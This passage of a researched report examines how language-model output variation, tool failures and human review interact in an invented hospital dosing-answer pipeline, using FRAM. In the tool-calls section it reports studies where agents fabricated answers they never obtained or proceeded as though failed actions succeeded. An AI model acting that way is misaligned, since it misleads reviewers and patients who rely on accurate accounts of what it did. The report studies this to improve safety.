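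The resulting differences are tiny, and most have no effect. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), they change the output when the two top scores are so close that a difference in the last digit puts the other token first. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on Qwen3-235B at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the arithmetic routines were replaced with ones that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

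*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the number and version of the graphics processors as causes of varying output. It finds the problem worse in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps, because a rounding difference in an early step can change the later steps and sometimes the answer. In Functional Resonance Analysis Method terms, setting the temperature to zero removes internal variation from sampling but leaves external variation from server load. In the hospital's case, other customers' requests to the same vendor would be part of the working conditions of the function "draft the answer".

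### Repeating the same request

In October 2026, Suzuki tested what a customer of a commercial service would see. He used seven models, each through two routes, such as the developer's own service and a cloud provider, giving fourteen deployments. Each deployment received 70 prompts asking whether documents on a glucose meter met a requirement from US Food and Drug Administration guidance. The model had to answer with a label ("Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine"), a reason and quotations. Suzuki sent each prompt five times a day on two consecutive days and requested temperature zero wherever the service accepted the setting.

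Every deployment gave a different output for at least one prompt, and twelve of the fourteen changed at least one label. Within a single day, the number of prompts with a changed label ranged from 0 to 18 of 70. One requirement was for at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" in one run, citing a study with ten meters. It answered "Not satisfied" in another, citing a different study in the same document, and "Cannot determine" in the remaining three.

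The cited passages changed more often than the label. For Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's own service, the passages changed on 23 prompts and the label on 11. A pharmacist who checks a draft against its source may therefore see a different source each time, even though the dose is the same. Labels also changed with short prompts. With six retrieved passages per prompt, which is close to the hospital's arrangement, they changed on up to 7 of 49 prompts.

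Much of this variation is ordinary sampling. Eight of the deployments rejected temperature zero, and four accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that ran at temperature zero without writing out reasoning first. Its label changed on 4 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's. Suzuki also ran an open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, on his own server with eight senders at once. With ordinary arithmetic, the text varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the label on 5, but neither varied with arithmetic that does not depend on the batch.

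A test on a single day can miss some changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on a given day, but its label changed between the first day and the second on one or two prompts, depending on the route. Response times also varied. The median for Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.2 seconds through Anthropic's service and 10.0 seconds through Amazon's, although Suzuki took these measurements eight days apart.

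Suzuki measured only whether outputs repeat, not whether they are correct, so a system that gave the wrong dose in identical words every time would score perfectly. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by ten per cent or more between runs at temperature zero.

### Success on every one of k attempts

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, usually with tool calls, so variation in an early step can change every later step. Researchers measure the effect by giving an agent the same task several times. As *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) explains, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. For the hospital, pass^k is more relevant because each patient gets one answer, not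 the best of several.

Researchers estimate pass^k by running a task n times and counting the c successes. They divide the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. There is one way to choose eight runs from the eight successes and 45 ways to choose eight from all ten, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2 per cent. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row are well served. But an agent whose true success rate is 80 per cent would serve eight users in a row with probability 0.8⁸, about 17 per cent. The 2.2 per cent estimate, which comes from ten runs, is very unsteady. Seven successes would have given zero, and nine would have given 20 per cent. The estimate becomes steadier when n is much larger than k or when researchers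 average it over many tasks.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) wrote 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and gave each model 20 attempts at each task. Every attempt started from the same database. A simulated user made the request and supplied further details when the agent asked. Programs then checked the final state of the database and rejected missing, wrong or extra changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50 per cent of attempts, but it succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 47.53 per cent of tasks. The corresponding figures for Kimi-K3 were 57.37 and 17.60 per cent.

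If every task gave Claude Opus 5 the same 66.5 per cent chance on each attempt, it would complete all 20 attempts on only about 0.03 per cent of tasks. The actual figure is much higher because the model does nearly half of the tasks reliably and its failures are concentrated in the others. Qwen3.8-27B was inconsistent on a larger share of tasks. It succeeded on all 20 attempts for 10.93 per cent of tasks, on none for 10.65 per cent, and on some but not all for the remaining 78.42 per cent. Some of that variation probably came from the simulated user, whose replies can also differ between attempts.

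Coding agents show the same gap. *SWE Atlas* (2026) gives agents three attempts at each software task, and scores drop by a factor of two to three when every attempt must succeed instead of at least one.

An agent's runs can differ in more than whether they succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between consistency in the outcome, in the path an agent takes, and in the money and computing it uses. In a FRAM model, a longer path may show up as a late output, and a different path may involve couplings that were inactive in the previous run. The draft is the input to the pharmacist's review, so its content and any delay both affect her directly. An agent's text can also be an input to software, because the request in a tool call is model output and varies for the same reasons.

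### Tool calls

The request in a tool call names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a patient's number and the kind of test. The software replies with text, which is added to the prompt. As with the kidney lookup, either the request or the reply can vary. The model may give the wrong arguments, and the software may be slow, return only part of the data or have changed since the developers connected it.

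Most researchers study tool calls by deliberately causing poor results, so their percentages measure how agents react to those results, not how often working tools produce them. An operator would have to get that frequency from the pipeline's own logs.

In the most detailed of these experiments, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks in simulated settings such as a file system and a travel-booking service. In each test run, one tool call went wrong in one of four ways: the call timed out, the tool disappeared, a parameter had a new name, or the call succeeded but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number altered by 20 to 60 per cent. All later calls worked normally. Kraishan recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem, whether it changed its plan, and whether the task ended as it did in an undisturbed run by the same model.

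The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. Both figures overstate how well errors were detected, because the agents also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of runs in which nothing was wrong. Reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their plans more often, so the two groups recovered at about the same rate. The models were not the strongest of 2026, and one of the pairs was Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning.

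A second model judged whether an agent had noticed, and agreed with a human reader on 85.9 per cent of a sample. Corrected for chance agreement, kappa was 0.69, where 1 is perfect. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by comparing agents' final answers with the known answers. Two judges agreed much more closely on that comparison (0.91) than on descriptions of the agents' behaviour (0.58).

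In that study, agents recovered correctly from a tool failure in 19 to 68 per cent of runs, and in 6 to 26 per cent they fabricated a specific answer that they had never obtained. Fabrication was most common with partial data, at up to 38 per cent of runs, while an outright refusal by the tool usually led the agent to admit that it had no answer. The error typically occurred when the agent first received and accepted the data, before any retry. In the invented hospital, an example of partial data would be a lookup that returned three of a patient's four kidney results, omitting the latest, with nothing in the reply to show that a value was missing.

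Tool trouble also dominated the failures in Li and colleagues' tasks, which included no deliberate breakdowns. On average across models, the main feature of 79.9 per cent of failed attempts was that the agent did not recover from an error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup. Some agents carried on as though the action had succeeded. In another 10.3 per cent, the tool worked but the agent had changed the wrong record or entered the wrong value. Li and colleagues assigned each failure to one category by its visible signs, so the shares do not prove what caused the failures.

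A timeout doesn't show whether the action took place, because the other system may have completed it but replied too late. Mansoor and Phadke (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, note that common agent software treats every call as either a success or a failure, so an agent may repeat an action that has already happened. They reproduced such duplicates in a simulation that included late replies, half-finished updates and changes that became visible only after a delay. In the hospital, repeating the lookup of a kidney result would take a few seconds, but repeating an order for a blood test would mean drawing the patient's blood a second time.

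A tool's developer decides how its failures are reported. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) examined widely used software for running language models and routing requests to them, and found that none of it rewrote or annotated a failed result before the model received it. So a developer who returns an empty list when a database is down hides the failure from every agent that uses the tool.

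In the hospital's busy run, the kidney result came too late and the draft started before this precondition was met. If the result belongs to another patient, the precondition appears to be met and the draft starts normally, but with a wrong number. An analyst who records only whether the coupling is active would find nothing unusual. The pharmacist would see the same wrong number if she opened the result. Retries also affect the time aspect. After a fault, Kraishan's agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2 per cent of runs, during which the pharmacist would have nothing to review.

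### Ordinary variation and outright faults

Different wording in a draft is ordinary variation, because the model is working as its designers intended. A tool that no longer exists is a fault that a technician can find and repair. Several of the cases above fall between the two.

Whether a slow reply counts as a fault depends on the chosen waiting limit. If the limit had been twenty seconds instead of ten, the kidney lookup in the hospital's busy run would have counted only as late.

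Whether a vendor's change seems routine depends on the period under study. A renamed parameter breaks the call on the day it happens, but over a year such changes are routine. Some vendor changes cause no error. During Suzuki's experiment, one of Google's two services began to answer requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash with Gemini 3.6 Flash, as Google's release notes had announced. A customer who had tested the older model was now using a different one under the old name.

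Repeated runs help to separate variation from lasting faults, because only variation changes from run to run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses repeated runs to sort tasks into those an agent solves every time, sometimes or never. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task of one type right on all three attempts. Their poor results on that type persisted across attempts, which points to a steady weakness. A FRAM analyst should treat such a weakness as a constant error in the function, like a review rule that was bad from the start, and look for resonance among the tasks whose outcomes vary.

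The effect of a fault can also be smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. In Kraishan's experiment, two undisturbed runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9 per cent. Kraishan could not distinguish any effect of timeouts, renamed parameters or wrong values from the usual differences between runs. Those faults may still have done damage, since his measure counts any departure from the reference run, harmless or not, which makes it noisy.

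Rare variation is the hardest to detect. If each answer has a probability p of departing from the usual one, the chance that five runs all give the usual answer is (1 − p)⁵. This falls below 5 per cent only when p exceeds 45 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, Suzuki's five identical runs therefore rule out only departure rates above 45 per cent. To rule out a rate of 1 per cent, the hospital's analysts would need about 300 identical answers to the same question.

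## How human review varies

Researchers study how human review varies by giving many people the same cases under different conditions, or by following reviewers at work for months. They cannot test a reviewer by sending the same prompt ten times, as Suzuki did with language models, because a person remembers the first answer. Most recent studies concern doctors who read a model's diagnoses and developers who read code a model wrote.

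### Why quick and thorough reviews are both normal

In the invented hospital, the pharmacist's review has the draft as its input, her expertise as a resource, the drug round as its time limit and the review rule as its control. The rule is the same every evening, but it only requires her to approve each answer, so she decides how closely to read each of the forty answers she reviews in an evening.

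People who work with AI agents describe similar decisions in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). They checked less when they were short of time, when little was at stake, or when the agent had done well so far. One asked an agent to implement something, checked a few functions and moved on without reading the code. Some skipped checks on purpose because the work was unimportant. Others noticed they had skipped them only when an output surprised them. One said that under pressure "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly".

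Checking less can also be the sensible choice. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the example of a financial brief whose figures come from nine lines of company accounts. Each line takes 3 minutes to look up, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contain an error. The paper tested this reasoning on an AI reviewer, so it describes when checking would save time, but not what people do.

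A wrong dose does far more harm than a wrong figure. Suppose a full check takes the pharmacist 5 minutes, and the hospital counts a harmful dose as equivalent to 100 hours of work. Full checks would be worth the time even if only one draft in 1,200 contained a harmful dose. But she does not have the 200 minutes that forty full checks would take, so she can fully check only some of the drafts.

Analysts rating the review function should expect the same competent pharmacist to spend twenty seconds on some drafts and five minutes on others. A twenty-second review is precise if the draft is right and imprecise if it is wrong, even though the pharmacist does the same thing in both cases. Analysts can therefore judge how well a reviewer checks only from drafts that contain errors.

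### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Researchers first described it in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed the bias to how people divide limited attention among tasks.

Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from mid-2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9 per cent, a gap of 14 points after adjustment.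 If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the gap on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from the lack of correct advice rather than harm from following flawed advice.

Expertise reduces the effect of wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly.

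Researchers can distinguish errors that advice causes from errors it fails to prevent by asking people to answer before they see the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they moved to the system's side of a 25 per cent threshold 67 times. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, which is 7 per cent of all assessments. That rate is lower than the radiologists' results, but the 560 assessments include cases in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. Under time pressure, the rate stayed at about 7 per cent and the errors were larger, although there were too few cases for more than a descriptive comparison.

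Labelling a draft as AI-written seems to be a weak control because it changes little about how people review it. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they trusted AI-written code less at first, but they reported checking it in much the same way as human-written code. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which each participant reviewed four code changes, two of them labelled as AI-assisted. The code author's seniority biased the reviews, but the label did not.

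### Reading the explanation before the work

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 dermatology physicians who were in much the same position as a pharmacist who sees a draft beside a guideline passage. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw an assistant's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

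The citations mattered most when the physician was right and the assistant was wrong, which happened 48 times. Physicians who thought no citation supported the assistant's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a citation did support it kept their own in 8 of 23. These numbers are small. The physicians also rated the citations after reading the answer, so a persuasive answer may have influenced both the rating and the decision.

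The result still fits the busy run in the invented hospital, where the pharmacist compared the dose with the passage beside it. The passage supported that dose for patients with mildly reduced kidney function. Her check could show that the draft matched its source, but not that the source applied to this patient.

Reading a model's review first also influences where reviewers look. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted faults in small programs and had 29 developers complete 72 reviews. They asked each developer to review one program unaided, another starting from a review by ChatGPT, and a third starting from a review that listed every planted fault. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89 per cent of its points and looked mainly at the places it mentioned. They found more minor faults than they did unaided, but no more serious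 ones. Even the complete list saved no time, because developers still had to check each comment against the code. Newer models may flag more of the serious faults, but reviewers would probably still miss any fault the model missed.

Studies disagree about how a model's explanations affect human review. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises several studies in which explanations made people agree more with a model whether it was right or wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared checking an AI answer with the whole source document, the retrieved passages or a model's explanation. The passages and the explanation made checking more efficient than the whole document did, without lowering overall accuracy, but people with the explanation were worse at detecting the AI's errors.

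Explanations improved people's performance in other experiments. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, recovered from 47.5 per cent of wrong AI answers when they saw the model's explanation, against 27.5 per cent when they saw only the answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw a step-by-step explanation scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis.

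Spitzer and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that the explanations helped radiologists spot the model's errors. The model was right in 80 per cent of cases when it explained its steps and in 75 per cent when it did not. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time when it came with the steps, about as often as when it came without them (25.0 or 30.6 per cent, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct). A ranked list of five diagnoses was clearly harmful, because radiologists followed a wrong first entry 63 to 80 per cent of the time.

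Differences between tasks may explain much of the disagreement. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to find a faulty step in the reasoning, but a dose depends on a laboratory value that the explanation may never mention. Readers can also protect themselves by opening the evidence. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64 per cent of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and explanations did not make them over-rely on the model. Those participants had no other work to do, while the hospital's pharmacist has nine more answers to check.

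### Rare errors and fatigue

Experimenters plant many errors, which made up 30 per cent of the later suggestions in Dratsch's study and half of those in the Pakistani trial. A working pipeline should err far less often, which makes each error harder to notice. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), people monitoring for a signal detect it less well the rarer it is and the longer they watch. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites visual search experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who found that newly trained airport screeners also miss rare targets.

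Reading a paragraph is a different task from watching a display or searching an image, so the size of the effect on draft answers is uncertain, but its direction is a concern for the hospital. If one draft in 200 were wrong, the pharmacist would see one every five evenings, and by then a long run of correct drafts would have given her good reason to read quickly.

Evidence on fatigue is thinner. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a study of 182 open-source projects, cites earlier findings that reviewers pay less attention to the later parts of a large code change. A developer quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) said that reading AI-generated code for a few hours was more draining than writing code for twice as long. This one account does not show that tired reviewers miss more.

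### Review load

The longest record of how a growing queue affects review comes from one software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before the developer merges it into the shared version.

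| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

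The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold and its reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for close reading, and the extra work received a lighter check or none. However, a reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say.

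Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9 to 15 per cent. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that the measures miss undetected defects, service incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

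The study therefore shows that review became rarer and shallower, but not whether reviewers caught fewer faults. The merge rate is weak evidence because it depends on review, which had changed. A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, and people who read less code may notice fewer problems. Reverts would also have stayed flat if close reading had prevented few of them before, if the automated reviewers caught the faults, or if developers gave the AI safer work. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need code with known faults, like the programs that Tufano and colleagues prepared.

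The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on tool budgets, and its developers chose when to start using the tools. He and colleagues compared developers with their co-workers in the same months and attribute a 1.46-fold rise in output to AI, less than the overall doubling.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in the repositories of 224 organisations, human comments per thousand lines had fallen on every type of pull request, including those written by humans. AI-written changes were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to receive a human review, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap.

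Counts of reviews can mislead in either direction. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61 per cent of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code, had no review at all. But in repositories with both AI-written and human-written changes, its figures show that a person took part in reviewing 30 per cent of all AI-written changes and 31 per cent of human-written ones. People's comments differed more, with 94 per cent counting as review on human-written changes and 66 per cent on AI-written ones, where many of the rest were instructions to an AI agent. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers were trying to understand the change in 31 per cent of their comments on human-written code and 17 per cent on agents' code.

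Models with similar accuracy can send different amounts of work to reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. If the hospital replaced its language model with one that had the same score, the pharmacist's queue could still grow by a third.

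### When checking improves the result

Human checking can be very effective. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the invented treatment, but the least experienced left it in.

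In other studies a person adds little or nothing to what the model does alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) compared doctors who had a language model with doctors who had only the usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants scored 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, which was not a significant difference, while the model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. In a 2026 trial cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with AI did better than doctors without it but not clearly better than the AI alone. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians may even have lowered the assistant's score. The assistant correctly answered 168 (87.5 per cent) of the 192 questions that three physicians rated, while physicians using it scored 82.6 per cent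 on the full set.

Whether a reviewer improves the result depends on how many wrong drafts she corrects and how many right ones she spoils. Let q be the share of drafts that are wrong, d the share of those that she puts right, and f the share of right drafts that she changes to something wrong. The gain in accuracy is then

q × d − (1 − q) × f

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong drafts and spoils one right draft in twenty. If 20 per cent of drafts are wrong, she raises accuracy by 6 points. If only 2 per cent are wrong, she lowers it by 3.9 points. She breaks even when about 9 per cent are wrong, so the same reviewer can improve a weak model's output and make a strong model's output worse. If she sends doubtful drafts back to the ward with a query instead of overruling them, her mistaken doubts take up time but don't reduce accuracy.

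A reviewer corrects more when she has evidence the model lacked. Someone checking a dictated note can often replay the recording or remember the visit, but a doctor who reads the same written case as the model can add only expertise. People defer to an output more as it becomes harder to corroborate, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

How much reviewers benefit from AI advice depends on their expertise. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from a language model helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. Reviewers cannot easily tell whether the advice is helping or hurting them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, AI made 65 more accurate and 26 less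 accurate, and both groups rated its influence higher than students whose accuracy did not change. Trials of redesigned review have begun, including one of a behavioural nudge for 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

Review also depends on the kind of error. A reviewer can delete an invented splint from the draft, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to correct, and *For the record* notes that reviewers may find omissions especially hard to spot. In the hospital's busy run, the draft left out the kidney result, and the pharmacist could have noticed only by asking herself what a complete answer would contain.

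## How ordinary variations combine into harm

Repeated tests measure how often a search misses a passage or a reviewer approves a bad draft, but not how often both happen to the same answer. In the third step of the method, analysts follow the couplings from one function to the next and judge how variation in an output affects the function that receives it.

### Following variation through the couplings

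Hollnagel advises doing this for one instantiation at a time, using the variability analysts would expect under its conditions. When analysts study a new procedure rather than an accident, they look for couplings that could become critical. They do most of this work by hand, but the Visualiser lets them record the order in which couplings become active as they reason through a scenario, then play the recording back for discussion.

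The analyst rates each active coupling by whether the upstream output amplifies the downstream function's variability, damps it, or has no effect on it. The precision rating from the second step applies in the same way to every aspect, so the less precise the output, the more variability it may add.

The effect of timing depends on the aspect. *A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino, 2017) gives the example of a precondition. If it arrives late, the downstream function loses time, which amplifies variability. If it arrives on time, it may damp variability, and if it arrives early, it may cause a false start, which also amplifies variability. Hollnagel's 2012 book lists typical effects of this kind, but Patriarca and colleagues advise analysts to assess each coupling separately.

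The table does this for one coupling of each kind in the invented hospital.

| Coupling | Early | On time | Late or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: draft answer, to the review | Damps: more time to read it | No effect | Amplifies: the check is hurried |
| Precondition: kidney result, to the draft | Amplifies: the value may be out of date | Damps: a number replaces a guess | Amplifies: the model guesses |
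| Resource: guideline passages, to the review | No effect | Damps: the pharmacist can compare the dose | Amplifies: she relies on memory |
| Control: review rule, to the review | No effect | Damps: pharmacists check in similar ways | Amplifies: each follows her own habits |
| Time: start of the drug round, to the review | Amplifies: less time to check | No effect | Damps: more time to check |

A late draft makes the review worse but a late drug round makes it better, so analysts cannot derive the rating from lateness alone.

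Variation can also change form between functions. In the hospital's busy run, the kidney result was precise but late. The software stopped waiting after ten seconds, so the draft was on time but imprecise. The drug round put a similar limit on the pharmacist, whose review was also on time but imprecise. If the hospital monitored only response times, it would notice the slow laboratory system but miss the imprecise draft and review.

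Hollnagel calls this exchange of precision for speed the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. The Variability Tracer, an early feature of the Visualiser, illustrated it with coloured bars. According to *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (2024), forcing a function that already varied to be on time made it less precise, and forcing it to be precise made it more likely to be late. The paper calls these results simplistic because the tracer had no structured way to determine which couplings would be active in a given run.

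Whether a downstream function damps variation depends partly on what people expect. Hollnagel points out that one person's adjustments become part of the next person's working conditions. People usually assume that the work before theirs followed established practice, and in a stable workplace their adjustments gradually come to fit one another. A pharmacist who has used the assistant for months may have learned that its drafts nearly always take the kidney result into account, so she seldom opens the result herself. The habit works on quiet evenings, when she learned it. On a busy evening, the draft may not have used the result, and she has no reason to suspect the omission. A new model version could also make the habit unreliable, even if its answers were better on average, because its errors might occur in places she had learned not to check.

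### Conditions that affect several functions

Functions vary because of working conditions as well as couplings. *An Application of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)* (Hollnagel, 2013), a report for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, uses an older version of the method with a list of eleven common conditions, including staff and equipment, training, communication and available time. Analysts rate each condition as adequate, inadequate or unpredictable, and look up how much variability to expect. The expected variability is small when conditions are adequate, high when time is inadequate, and very high when time is unpredictable.

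The report applies the list to planning work shortly after a reorganisation. Hollnagel rated four conditions as inadequate (resources, training, communication and time) and concluded that the planning could vary greatly. He presents the ratings as an illustration that others may dispute. Under his rule, one inadequate condition is enough for a rating of noticeable or high variability, so a function with four may get the same rating as a function with one.

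The rule also treats functions one at a time, but a shortage of time can affect several at once. Just before the hospital's drug round, questions arrive faster, the search server and the laboratory system slow down, and drafts pile up in front of the pharmacist. The hospital's function table has no coupling for this load. If analysts recorded it as an external cause of variation, they would enter it in three separate descriptions, and nothing in the diagram would connect them. They could instead add a background function, "generate the ward's demand", and couple its output to the search, the lookup and the review.

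### Turning the ratings into scores

Patriarca and colleagues converted the ratings into numbers to study runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway by mistake. Their model had 24 functions, and three air traffic management experts supplied the values.

Each upstream output gets two scores. The timing score, Vᵀ, is 1 for on time, 2 for too early, 3 for too late and 4 for not at all. The precision score, Vᴾ, is 1 for precise, 2 for acceptable, 3 for imprecise and 4 for wrong. (The raised letters are labels, not powers.) The output's variability, OV, is the product of the two:

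OV = Vᵀ × Vᴾ

Each coupling also has a factor for timing, aᵀ, and a factor for precision, aᴾ. Either factor is 2 if the output amplifies the downstream function's variability, 1 if it has no effect and 0.5 if it damps it. The coupling's variability, CV, is then:

CV = OV × aᵀ × aᴾ

The last factor, e, represents the scenario. Analysts choose m conditions, such as traffic or staffing. In a given scenario, condition k has a value Sₖ of 4 for high variability, 2 for low and 1 for none. Its impact on the upstream function, bₖ, is 1 if high, 0.5 if moderate and 0 if absent. The scenario factor is the average of the products, but never less than 1:

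e = max{1, (S₁b₁ + S₂b₂ + … + Sₘbₘ) ÷ m}

The overall index for the coupling, VPN, multiplies everything together:

VPN = Vᵀ × Vᴾ × aᵀ × aᴾ × e

One coupling carries the hospital's kidney result to the draft. On a busy evening, the result is correct but arrives too late to be useful, so Vᵀ is 4 and Vᴾ is 1. The lateness amplifies the draft's variability, so aᵀ is 2, and the analysts leave aᴾ at 1. The coupling's variability is 4 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 8.

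Suppose the analysts consider three conditions. The load on the laboratory system has a value of 4 and a full impact (1) on the lookup. The state of the hospital's procedures has a value of 1 and a moderate impact (0.5). Pharmacy staffing has a value of 2 but no impact (0). The scenario factor is (4 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) ÷ 3 = 1.5, and the index is 8 × 1.5 = 12. On a quiet afternoon, when the result arrives on time and damps the draft's variability, the index would be 0.5.

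### Monte Carlo simulation

A single score cannot describe a function that is usually on time but sometimes very late, so Patriarca and colleagues give each output a probability for each score. An output that is typically on time has a 70 per cent chance of a timing score of 1, a 15 per cent chance of 2, a 10 per cent chance of 3 and a 5 per cent chance of 4. For an output that is typically precise, the corresponding probabilities are 70, 20, 5 and 5 per cent. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws both scores at random and calculates the index, repeating this 1,000 times.

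The paper sets a threshold of 24, the index for an output that is too late (3) and acceptable (2), with an amplifying factor of 2 and a scenario factor of 2. A coupling is critical if more than 5 per cent of the runs exceed the threshold. Three or more functions linked by at least two critical couplings form a critical path, which the analysts investigate first.

The hospital's analysts could assess a single coupling without a simulation. If the kidney lookup is typically on time and precise, and the three factors stay at 2, 1 and 1.5, the index is three times the product of the timing and precision scores. It exceeds 24 only when both scores are 3 or 4. The probability of such a score is 15 per cent for timing and 10 per cent for precision, so the probability of both is 1.5 per cent and the coupling is not critical.

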